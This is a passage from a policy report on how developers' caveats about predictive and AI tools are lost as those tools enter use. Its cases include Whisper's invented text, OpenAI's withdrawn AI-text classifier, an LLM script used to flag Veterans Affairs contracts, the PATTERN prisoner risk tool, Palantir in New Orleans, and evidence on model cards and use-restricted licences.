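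By 2026, newer systems from developers other than OpenAI were also producing text from pure noise, which changes one earlier conclusion. Koenecke and colleagues had considered invented text specific to OpenAI after finding none when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies. That comparison favoured the rivals, since the researchers had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them.

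Developers can also pass the fault on by training new models on Whisper's transcripts. OpenAI itself trained Whisper large-v3 on one million hours of ordinary labelled audio and four million hours that large-v2 had transcribed. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) lists Distil-Whisper and the Japanese model Kotoba-Whisper among the outside derivatives trained this way. However, according to *Calm-Whisper*, Distil-Whisper invents less text than the original on long recordings.

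Engineers have found partial remedies. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the numbers inside the encoder while the model was running, which cut large-v3's rate from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The modified model in *Calm-Whisper* reduced invented text on recordings without speech by more than 80%. A hospital therefore needs to know whether a product contains Whisper and, if so, which version and which fixes the supplier uses.

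### A text detector that lasted less than six months

OpenAI attached a clearer warning to a tool for teachers. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and schools soon worried that students would hand in its work as their own. On 31 January 2023 the company released a free classifier that estimated whether a person or an AI had written a text.

OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), that nobody should use the classifier "as a primary decision-making tool". The tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and OpenAI recommended it only for English. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on making its systems safer, told Fortune (2023) that people shouldn't rely on it alone when making decisions.

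OpenAI also published the error rates. On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of those written by AI and wrongly flagged 9% of those written by people. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100:

| | AI wrote it | Student wrote it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 81 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 74 | 819 | 893 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 24% of flagged essays would be AI-written, so a teacher who acted on the flag alone would accuse about three honest students for every cheat. The teacher would also learn little from a clean result, because 8% of unflagged essays would be AI-written, compared with 10% of all essays. The tool might make fewer errors on ordinary homework than on OpenAI's difficult texts, but a school would have to test it on its own students' work to find out.

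OpenAI suggested using the classifier as "a complement to other methods", which is reasonable but hard to apply. If a teacher already thinks there is an even chance that a student cheated, a flag raises that chance to 74%. That may justify a conversation with the student, but it hardly justifies a finding of misconduct. A teacher could also follow the warning simply by citing another reason, such as a sudden improvement in style, much as Wisconsin's judges can cite a criminal record alongside a COMPAS score.

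On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the classifier because of its "low rate of accuracy". The caveat had accompanied the tool from its launch, but launching and withdrawing it doesn't amount to drift. Drift would require a school to have punished a student because of this tool, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor Fortune's report describes such a case. A punishment based on another company's detector would be a separate case, to be judged by whatever limits that company had set.

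The published error rates are out of date because they describe a discontinued tool tested on the AI writing of early 2023. Schools could still use other detectors after OpenAI withdrew its own, and some of these were already available when OpenAI's launched. Unlike the owners of the face datasets, OpenAI left its original warning online and added the reason for the withdrawal above it, so teachers who look for the classifier can still find both.

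### A script for cancelling veterans' contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, turned a general language model into a tool for cutting contracts in about a day. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, had sent him to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Veterans Affairs had about 76,000. Lavingia, who had no background in health care or government, wrote the first version on his second day with AI's help. He used an older OpenAI model that the department was already paying for.

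ProPublica obtained the code and reconstructed how it worked. The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's number and total value in a first pass, then decided in a second whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the department could cancel. He told it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care but didn't explain how the department worked or which services the law required.

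Both passes made serious errors. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged the department's internet service because that was "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It extracted no details from a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, then flagged that contract for lack of evidence that the service was essential. The script therefore treated missing information as a reason to cancel, even though much of the information was missing because the script had cut the documents short.

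A newer model could avoid some of these errors. In 2025, OpenAI already offered models that could process more than 50 times as much text. The correct contract values were in public databases, so finding them didn't require a language model. But even a better model couldn't have identified which services the department could take over, because nobody had given it information about staff or budgets.

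The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. This doesn't prove that the list caused the cancellations, because the department had ended nearly 600 contracts, and about 16 of those would have been on the list if it had chosen them at random. The true overlap may be much larger than two dozen, because the department had not disclosed everything it cancelled.

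Pete Kasperowicz, the department's press secretary, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". He said employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each contract several times before cancelling it. Lavingia agreed that people had made the final decisions and said staff had corrected the errors in value. Other employees said the process was so opaque that they couldn't tell who had made the decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours and 255 characters to justify keeping a contract. If reviewers of his list worked under similar limits, they would have had little chance to catch a mistake about a ceiling lift.

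"I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," Lavingia told ProPublica, in an article published that June. The caveat is as plain as any in the report, but he gave it after the department had used his list. Officials wanted a fast way to make cuts, and he had built the script for exactly this decision, so the case fails the test for drift for much the same reasons as Robodebt.

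In late March, with Musk's approval, Lavingia had also published a version of the code and invited others to use and improve it. He told ProPublica that "it would have been cool if the entire federal government used this script". The department wouldn't say whether it would keep using the tool. If an agency adopted the code after June 2025 and cancelled contracts based on its output, that would be a case of drift, because Lavingia's warning was on record by then.

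## By which institutional routes do prototypes enter use, and where are the caveats lost?

Prototypes have entered use by at least six routes, which differ in who decides, which documents those people see and which part of the caveat is lost. An agency can download Lavingia's contract-cutting script without paying for it or telling him. The Dutch probation service adopted OxRec through a far more formal process, which included commissioning a study.

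| Route | Who decides | What paper passes between the parties | What tends to fall away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant-funded pilot | A funder and the heads of an agency | Grant application, progress reports | The end date and the evaluation |
| Law requiring a "validated" tool | Legislators, then the officials who choose the tool | A statute and a validation report | The population and decision the validation covered |
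| University spin-off | Researchers who now sell the tool, and a buyer | A contract and sales material | The uncertainty in the results |
| Free distribution or free trial | A mayor, one police officer, an employee | Terms of use or a short agreement | Any limit that a purchasing review would have brought up |
| Repurposing inside an agency | Managers, or whoever receives the score | A memo, or nothing | The intended use |
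| Reuse of code, data or weights | A developer the makers may never meet | A licence file or download page | Often the whole caveat |

Many tools take more than one route. COMPAS came from a company that a professor had co-founded, and Wisconsin later repurposed it from supervision to sentencing. Arkansas first used interRAI's questionnaire to decide who was eligible for home care, and later to set how many hours of care each person received.

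Grants help explain why several American police forces began forecasting crime at around the same time. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, began funding pilot projects in 2009, and Type Investigations (2018) reported that the agency's grants supported the best-known programmes, in Chicago and Los Angeles. A grant gives a pilot a nominal end date, but it also pays for new versions before then. Chicago's police were already using Version 5 of their programme by the time RAND published its evaluation of Version 1, and nobody evaluated the versions in between.

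In a spin-off, the sellers know the caveats better than anyone, but buyers may not hear them. PredPol's founders published their method and disclosed their interests. A police chief who read the paper closely could have learned that the 7.4% fall in crime did not come from comparing the software with human analysts, but the percentage alone did not show this. Even more is lost when developers reuse code or weights, because they may see no caveat at all. Most of the repositories offering face recognition models trained on Microsoft's photographs had dropped the restriction to non-commercial research.

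### What "validated" leaves out

A state can require by law that all its judges receive risk scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *Loomis* that several states had passed laws requiring that judges receive risk assessments at sentencing, while others only permitted it. Kentucky's 2011 reform, for example, requires judges to consider a defendant's assessed risk at sentencing, and it defines a pretrial risk assessment as an objective, research-based and validated tool.

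Legislators require tools to be "validated" to keep out bad ones. But a tool is validated only for a certain outcome in a certain population, and the word alone leaves both unspecified, along with the tolerable error rate and the threshold for "high risk". Legislators sensibly omit these details because they can't easily rewrite a statute each time new data arrive, so the officials who choose the tool have to decide them.

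Congress left gaps of this kind in the First Step Act, a prison reform that President Trump signed in December 2018. The attorney general had 210 days to release a system for assessing the risk and needs of federal prisoners. Cyphert (2020), in *Reprogramming Recidivism*, points out that Congress required an objective and statistically validated tool but did not define recidivism, choose a measure of accuracy or set the boundaries between risk levels. The attorney general passed these choices on to consultants. In April 2019, before the tool existed, Justice Roundtable (2019), a coalition of reform groups, warned that the law required risk assessment "in an unconventional and untested manner".

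Two of the consultants, Zachary Hamilton and Grant Duwe, received the data in early May 2019, and the department published their tool, PATTERN (the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), on 19 July. It gives points for facts such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed courses, and the total places a prisoner at minimum, low, medium or high risk. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019), the consultants developed and tested it on 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015. Within three years, 47% of them had been arrested again or returned to federal prison, and 15% had been arrested for a violent offence. The tool's AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.80, slightly better than OxRec's in Sweden.

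The main benefit of a good score is an earlier move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Under the Act, eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards that move for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes, and those who stay at minimum or low risk over two assessments can earn five more. Attorney General William Barr called the system "a good initial step" and promised to improve it. During its development, the federal prisons bureau's own researchers had stressed that a risk tool must be validated on each population it is used on.

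PATTERN met that condition and still contained mistakes. Two new consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, reviewed the data and code in autumn 2020, and the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports their findings. The developers had inadvertently counted each day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed work programme. They had also counted people as completing courses when the records showed only that they had taken part, and had used a prisoner's age at release, whereas prison staff scored age at assessment. Some of the points that staff used were also wrong.

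When Hester and Labrecque corrected the formula, about 11% of men and 10% of women in federal custody moved to a different risk level. The institute concluded that the errors did not undermine the overall approach, and the bureau promised to rescore anyone the errors might have affected, but the institute had to postpone the yearly revalidation that the Act requires until the tool was repaired. By then, staff had used the scores for most of a year. As with the Dutch software, a good AUC in the developers' data did not show that prison staff were measuring the same things.

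### The same score in a pandemic

On 26 March 2020, as Covid-19 spread in the prisons, Barr directed the bureau to move some vulnerable prisoners to home confinement, and he extended the use of PATTERN to these decisions. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Prioritization of Home Confinement As Appropriate in Response to COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), he told officials to weigh all the circumstances, including a prisoner's age, health, conduct and crime, but anyone whose PATTERN score was above "minimum" would not receive priority.

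The new use overlapped with the original one. Congress had already listed readiness for transfer to prerelease custody, which includes home confinement, among the system's uses, and the population was the same. But officials now had to weigh the danger of keeping a person in prison against the danger of sending them home, and PATTERN estimates only part of that second danger. It covers the three years after release, while a prisoner in home confinement is still in custody and, under Barr's memo, subject to location monitoring. The threshold was also stricter than the Act's, which treats low-risk prisoners much like minimum-risk ones when they use their credits.

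About 150 organisations signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to Attorney General Barr* (2020), which followed eight days later. They objected that PATTERN was not intended for this use. In the department's own sample, PATTERN had rated 30% of white men but only 7% of Black men as minimum risk. They also calculated that a prisoner with an 89% chance of avoiding rearrest or a return to prison for three years could fail to qualify.

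The bureau had meanwhile lowered the cutoff for minimum risk without telling the public. ProPublica's *Bill Barr Promised to Release Prisoners Threatened by Coronavirus* describes the effect on Blayne Davis, who was serving a sentence for fraud in a minimum-security camp in Louisiana. Under the chart published in 2019, a man with a violence score of 21 or less was at minimum risk. Davis had a score of 7 and waited for officials to call his name. They never did, and when he asked why, a staff member eventually handed him a chart from the bureau's intranet that set the limit at 6.

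Staff still calculated scores by hand when Davis missed by one point, and the bureau's researchers later acknowledged that these totals contained errors. A spokesman told ProPublica that the 2019 chart came from an interim report and that the department had always planned to update the tool. The department published an update in January 2020 without mentioning the stricter categories.

PATTERN's accuracy, as measured by the AUC, did not change when the limit fell from 21 to 6, because the AUC depends only on how the tool ranks people. A law that requires a validated tool therefore does not stop an official from changing the limit. "If you change the cut points, you've effectively changed the instrument," Brandon Garrett, a law professor who studies these tools, told ProPublica.

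It is not known how many prisoners stayed in prison because of the score. By 21 May 2020 the bureau had moved about 3,050 people to home confinement, or 1.8% of those under its supervision. About 20% would have counted as minimum risk under the 2019 chart, but other criteria excluded many of them. At the Coleman prison complex in Florida, the Department of Justice's inspector general found that officials had turned down 623 of the 919 prisoners they reviewed, for reasons that included the recidivism score, violent or sexual offences, and claims by other authorities.

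In April 2021 the Federal Bureau of Prisons opened the scheme to low-risk prisoners. Its *Brief Technical Evaluation Report* (2024) later compared people sent home under the pandemic rules with similar people who were not. In the year after they left custody, 3.7% of the first group were rearrested or returned to prison, against 5.0% of the second. This gives limited support to the critics who thought the first limit too strict. The comparison combines minimum-risk and low-risk people and leaves out many for whom the researchers found no match.

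PATTERN remained in use after the pandemic. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, an audit published in January 2026, found that version 1.3 had been in use since May 2022. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for that version. Under the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026), the policy in force since May, staff again use the score to help choose programmes for prisoners.

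By this report's test, the 2020 episode is repurposing with only a weak caveat, since "a good initial step" expresses a reservation but doesn't exclude any use. The case is still instructive because Barr signed both the reservation and the memo, eight months apart. He was both maker and user, so the caveat was not lost in passing from one person to another.

### A gift to New Orleans

Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military and intelligence contracts, gave New Orleans free use of its software in February 2012. Licences and support for the police version can cost millions of dollars a year. Because the company charged nothing and called the work philanthropy, its agreement with Mayor Mitch Landrieu never went through public procurement. The city council had no power to approve police contracts, but it would probably have noticed a budget item. The council's president, Jason Williams,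 first heard of the arrangement from reporters about six years later.

The software searched for links between people across social media and police databases, including the cards that officers filled in whenever they stopped someone, even if they made no arrest. Analysts started from everyone who had been shot between 2011 and 2013 and listed roughly 3,900 people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence. Police used the list to pick people for CeaseFire, a programme that offered job training and health services and threatened full prosecution of anyone who reoffended. The list mixed likely victims with likely offenders, as Chicago's later did.

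Palantir's *NOLA Murder Reduction White Paper* describes the mayor's strategy as a public health approach that directed scarce resources to the most vulnerable residents. This fairly describes the job training but hardly fits the threat of prosecution. Palantir also benefited from the gift, because it received city data to train its forecasting software and used the New Orleans programme to market itself to another law enforcement agency for a contract worth millions.

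Type Investigations' reporters described no document in which Palantir told the city what the predictions were unfit for. The nearest thing to a caveat came from Mary Matalin, a political consultant, on a radio programme in January 2014. She was on air with her husband, James Carville, a paid adviser to Palantir who had brought the company and the mayor together. "We're kind of a prototype," she said, adding that listeners would be fine "unless you're the cousin of some drug dealer that went bad". Her joke describes the method's weakness, since network analysis rates a person as higher risk because of whom they know.

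In May 2016 Courtney Bowman, a Palantir engineer who worked on civil liberties, stated a clearer condition. Bowman told a conference in Berkeley that such programmes work only if the community is comfortable with them and knows how the police use the information. Few people in New Orleans knew, and the programme continued for almost two more years. Bowman was speaking generally, and Palantir had helped prevent its own condition from being met, so New Orleans is at most a marginal case of drift.

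Robin Engel and Nicholas Corsaro, two University of Cincinnati researchers, had helped to design the police department's gang database and had evaluated the city's strategy against violence. They never had the chance to add a caveat, because they didn't know that the database fed Palantir's model. Corsaro told the reporters that predicting individual behaviour from last year's data was "just horseshit". Carville credited the project with cutting the murder rate by about a third. That claim is weaker because the city was trying several things at once and its evaluators did not know that prediction was one of them.

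A free trial can be a reasonable offer to a poor city with a terrible murder rate, and Williams said he might have welcomed the system if it protected people at risk. But the gift came without the price, specification and perhaps hearing that a purchase would have produced. Two weeks after the story appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement (Type Investigations, *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program*, 2018).

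### Why the warnings drop out

Before most of these tools existed, scholars had described several ways that caveats get lost. Bruno Latour did two years of fieldwork in a Californian laboratory that studied brain hormones. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), he and Steve Woolgar sorted scientific statements by how much hedging surrounded them. A new claim comes with qualifications about who reported it, by what method and under what conditions. As other scientists repeat the claim and build on it, they drop the qualifications, until they state it as plain fact or no longer state it at all.

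Descriptions of OxRec changed in much the same way. In 2016 its developers wrote that its accuracy for individuals was low. In 2019 they thought the Dutch test supported routine use, and by December 2025 the government's register called the tool a "scientifically based questionnaire". But in the laboratory, a claim lost its qualifications after rivals had tried and failed to refute it, whereas probation officials dropped OxRec's caveats while a law professor was publicly disputing the tool and before anyone had checked their software.

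In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, Donald MacKenzie found that the engineers closest to the technology knew how uncertain its accuracy was, and that opponents of the missile programmes doubted it too. The people in between, who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the evidence about them, doubted least. MacKenzie called this dip in doubt the certainty trough.

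Chicago had people in all three positions. The modellers distrusted their highest scores enough to cap them, civil liberties groups objected to the whole idea, and an intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score belonged to a gang. But most of the district commanders don't fit the theory. They usually didn't mention the list in the management meetings that researchers observed. A commander who ignores a score doesn't need to be certain about it, and the theory explains little about people who adopt a tool and then forget it.

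In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues describe a danger they call the portability trap. Computer scientists learn to write code that works in many settings, so they leave out whatever is peculiar to one of them. A system that suits one social setting can mislead or do harm in another, and nothing in the code prevents people from using it there.

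This describes how interRAI's groups reached Arkansas. The formula worked on any completed questionnaire, and the state could install it without the gradual start and staff discretion that Brant Fries recommended. The description explains less about who was at fault. Fries had considered the setting, and the state turned average care into a limit for each person. A software company's coding mistake also caused some of the harm, and that could have happened with a formula made in Arkansas for Arkansas.

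In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the law professor Bert-Jaap Koops reserves the term for changes that transform what a system is for but escape notice as they happen, so people lose the chance to contest them at the time. The lower cut-off for minimum risk fits this definition very well, since Davis found out about it only because he kept asking. Barr's memo doesn't fit, because he put the new use in writing and his critics answered within days.

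### Does a human decision-maker restore the caveat?

Agencies often respond to these worries by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, but automation bias limits how much that person can be expected to catch. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it were more likely to miss the event than those working alone. When it gave wrong advice, many followed it even though accurate instruments showed otherwise.

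A probation officer can stop looking further because a risk score is labelled "low", or give a "high" label more weight than what they have seen themselves. The second error is easier to discover, because somebody may appeal.

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They have trouble telling good predictions from bad ones, so they follow some wrong scores and override some right ones. He also argued that the promise of oversight is itself harmful, because it lets an agency defend a tool it could not otherwise justify and leaves frontline staff to take the blame.

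Evidence from Allegheny County only partly supports this argument. When researchers showed that the family screening tool would have produced a wide racial gap if it acted alone, the county replied that it never acts alone, which is the kind of defence Green had in mind. But the county's call screeners were less likely to follow the tool's scores when a technical fault had made them wrong, which one would not expect from Green's conclusion.

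The screeners had their own information and could act on it. Dutch probation officers could also depart from the score, but some of their training discouraged it, and Arkansas nurses had no power to change the hours. So staff can make up for a lost caveat in some offices, but an agency can't assume its own staff can without checking what they do when the score is wrong.

### The cost of waiting

An agency that declines to use a score can also do harm, because somebody still has to predict who will reoffend or which child is in danger, and people are not very good at it. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with a simple statistical rule, and in nearly all of them the rule did as well or better.

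Later evidence has supported Meehl. William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, collected 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and only eight of the studies clearly favoured the clinicians. Experience did not remove the clinicians' disadvantage, which was larger when they had interviewed the person. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas a caseworker may be inconsistent when tired and can be swayed by a vivid detail that predicts nothing.

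In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated how much a predictive model could reduce jailing before trial. They used records of people arrested in New York City, where judges decide whom to release before trial. They trained a model to predict who would fail to return to court, then simulated releasing people in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. By their most favourable estimate, the city could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. If that held in a city that jails 10,000 defendants a year, delaying the model's use by a year for further tests would mean jailing about 4,200 people unnecessarily.

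The same argument applies to Barr's memo. In March 2020 nobody had time to build a tool for a pandemic, and prison staff choosing by instinct could have been slower and no fairer. It made sense to consult PATTERN, which was available and ranked people reasonably well.

This evidence does justify comparing a tool with the people who would otherwise decide, rather than with perfection. Showing that a score makes mistakes is not enough without also showing how often those people make them. An agency that wants to keep relying on unaided judgement also bears some burden of proof, since that judgement rarely comes with a validation study either.

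Algorithms generally predict better than people, but a particular tool may not beat a particular group of people. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) gave untrained people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from Broward County. Their pooled predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and found that the algorithms' advantage returned under more realistic conditions, for instance when people did not learn after each case whether they had been right, which judges seldom learn either. The general finding still holds, but the size of the advantage depends on what the people know and how they learn.

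The gains can also shrink when a prediction is only advice. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a city that followed the ranking, whereas Kentucky gave its judges scores and let them decide. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found only a small increase in releases there, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. An agency that leaves the final decision to people can't expect to keep all of the formula's accuracy.

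Some decisions also require more than a prediction. A judge with a perfect forecast of reoffending would still have to decide what punishment a theft deserves. interRAI's groups described how much care people had received, and better statistics would not turn that description into a measure of how much they needed.

Most of the conditions in these cases were modest, and meeting them would seldom have meant waiting for perfect evidence. A few test cases would have exposed the swapped Dutch formulas, and publishing PATTERN's new cut-offs would not have delayed anyone's release. Weak human judgement is a good reason to start using a tool early, but it doesn't justify skipping checks that take almost no effort.

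### Whom does a caveat protect?

A more cynical view is that caveats mostly serve their intended purpose, which is to protect their authors from blame. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), the accounting professor Michael Power argued more generally that as professionals are held responsible for more outcomes, they pay more attention to risks to their own reputations and hedge their opinions. A developer who writes "not for high-risk decisions" can gain users and citations while someone else is held responsible for the decisions.

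Some of the caveats in these cases seem to have required little of the companies that issued them. OpenAI advised against high-risk uses of Whisper but released it under a licence that permits them. Clearview's code of conduct prohibits officers from relying on a match alone, so the company can describe a wrongful arrest as misuse. Neither company had to check whether users followed its caveat.

The LSI-R's manual is harder to explain this way. In it, Andrews and Bonta disclaimed a particular use, deciding the just penalty, while their publisher was selling the product to the people who write presentence reports. They may also have wanted to protect themselves, but outsiders can't know their motives, which made little difference to what happened next. Nine years later the Indiana Supreme Court quoted their disclaimer and made part of it binding on judges, which it could do because the disclaimer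 named a specific decision. OpenAI's advice against using Whisper in "high-risk domains" names no specific decision, so a court could do much less with it.

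## Which of the authors' own release practices slowed the drift?

To limit how people use a tool, some developers go beyond warnings and attach a licence that forbids certain uses, choose who gets access, or withdraw the tool when they learn of a problem. Researchers have counted how often developers do these things and traced what happens to the accompanying documents. Few have tested whether these practices changed how anyone used a tool, so the case for each rests more on plausible effects than on measured ones.

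### Do people write the limits down, and does anyone read them?

Documentation such as a model card works only if the person choosing a tool finds it, reads it and lets it change their plans. The same is true of datasheets, the equivalent for datasets that Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018).

Many developers release models without documenting their limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face by October 2022. Only 43% had a model card, although those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 17.4% had a section on limitations, compared with 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models. Only 11.6% of the limitations sections, or about 2% of all cards, contained a disclaimer, for instance that a medical model was not a diagnostic tool.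 The team searched by keyword, so it may have missed limitations under unusual headings.

Later counts depend heavily on the sample. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that about 67% of models had a card by 2025, with a median length of 238 words. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that 99% of the models in its sample had no statement of out-of-scope uses, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found such a statement in roughly 60 of 100 cards. Most recently, *Learning From the Best* (2026) found text on intended uses, limits, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. Someone choosing among well-known models is therefore more likely to see a caveat than the overall figures suggest.

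When developers include caveats, they often copy them. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found in *RiskRAG* that 14% of 450,000 model cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of those repeated risk text word for word from an earlier card. A copied warning may be accurate for a derivative that inherits its parent's faults, but it can't cover the derivative's new purpose.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in November 2022, in which a Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed model cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29% over the next three weeks, while comparison models showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% in its comparison group. The researchers suggested that Thanksgiving might have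 hidden an effect in the second batch, but the holiday fell within the three-week period for both batches.

Downloads are also the wrong measure of whether a caveat works, because clear instructions should attract users while clear limits should deter some of them. The experiment gives mixed evidence that documentation helps a model spread, and no evidence that it stops people from using the model where it is unsuitable.

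Rao and colleagues came closer to testing whether a warning changes which model developers choose. They asked 38 developers to pick one of two similar models for a job, then showed them a short account of a real incident and the risk sections of the models' cards, and let them reconsider. One of the jobs was subtitling broadcasts, where Whisper was an option and the incident involved text it had invented. About 76% of the developers switched models. With a fuller report drafted by the team's own software, 82% switched.

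These effects are large, but the researchers had chosen pairs of models in which neither was clearly better, so the developers lost nothing by switching. The developers also read about the incident alongside the card, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. An agency that has already bought software and trained its staff would find it much harder to switch.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces is less encouraging. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, and found little direct evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI. Many practitioners skim a document and then ask the people who wrote it. This can work inside a company, but a hospital that downloads a model usually can't ask its makers. In one of the studies, people with a datasheet were more likely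 to raise ethical concerns unprompted, but people with and without one struggled to decide what to do about them. Clinics adopted Whisper despite the advice on its model card, which fits this pattern.

### Licences that forbid named uses

A licence turns the maker's request into a condition of use. Non-commercial licences let people copy a tool if they don't make money from it. Use-restricted licences allow copying, often for commercial purposes too, but forbid particular uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) promoted use-restricted licences as a way to make responsible use "legally enforceable", and many are now called RAIL, for Responsible AI License.

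The licence for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, forbids using the model for medical advice, for predicting whether someone will commit a crime, or for fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. The limit to "fully automated" decisions leaves a large gap. Judges in Wisconsin and probation officers in the Netherlands made the final decisions themselves, so that clause would not have applied to their risk scores, though the clause on predicting crime might have.

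Use-restricted licences are fairly common. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 repositories had adopted one by the end of 2023. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff and other colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, apparently counting only the 650,000 or so that had any licence. More than a million others had none. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), models with an acceptable-use policy fell from 14.5% of downloads in 2023 to 9.7% in 2025, when models with no documented licence received 31%.

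Licence restrictions rarely reach the finished application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from datasets to models and then to about 140,000 software projects. Only 0.4% of the projects that used a model with a use-restricted licence had the same kind of licence themselves. For non-commercial licences, the figure was 6.7%. Nearly all the projects instead had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code.

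Given the 0.4% figure, the next user is likely to see a label that suggests there are no restrictions. The other developers did not necessarily break the rules, because developers may publish their own code under a permissive licence as long as they pass on the model's terms with it.

A second audit suggests that developers seldom pass on even the simplest terms. Permissive licences require people to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the full text. Among applications that used models with both the text and the notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. Labels can also be wrong from the start. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) audited 1,858 text datasets, and *Permissive-Washing* notes that hosting sites had listed some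 of them under more permissive terms than their creators intended.

### The ban on military use of Llama

Meta lets people download its Llama language models but has forbidden military use. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army, described ChatBIT, a military tool they had built on an early Llama model. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Dawn, 2024) brought the paper to wider attention that November. Cheung wrote in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024) that ChatBIT appeared to do well in demonstrations of intelligence analysis and mission support.

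According to GZERO Media, Meta replied that this use broke its terms and that it had taken action, but it didn't specify the action. Probably no action could have removed the model from the researchers' computers. OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* notes that the researchers hadn't said whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. The terms failed to prevent a military adaptation, but the case doesn't show that an army used it to make decisions.

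Makers can also drop their own restrictions. Meta changed its policy in the same month to let US government agencies use Llama for such purposes, according to RSIS (2025), a research institute in Singapore. Fortune (2024) called the timing of Meta's campaign for national security work "slightly awkward" because it came days after the Reuters report.

### Who could enforce the terms?

A model's maker is the obvious party to enforce a licence that restricts its use, but the maker's legal position is weak. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that such a licence depends on owning a copyright, and that model weights probably don't qualify for one because they are purely functional. The maker could instead claim breach of contract, but some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't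 protect, and a person who got the weights from somebody else never agreed to the contract.

Jewitt and colleagues are more confident in their 2026 paper. They point out that courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences, and that applications use models much as they use other software components. The disagreement is mainly about whether weights count as a creative work, as program code does. By December 2024, no model maker had tested the question in court. Henderson and Lemley found that companies had suspended some accounts but had never sued for damages or a court order. Thousands of people had used Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its licence prohibits. It was the San Francisco city attorney who eventually sued websites that offered this service, and the suit was brought under public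 law.

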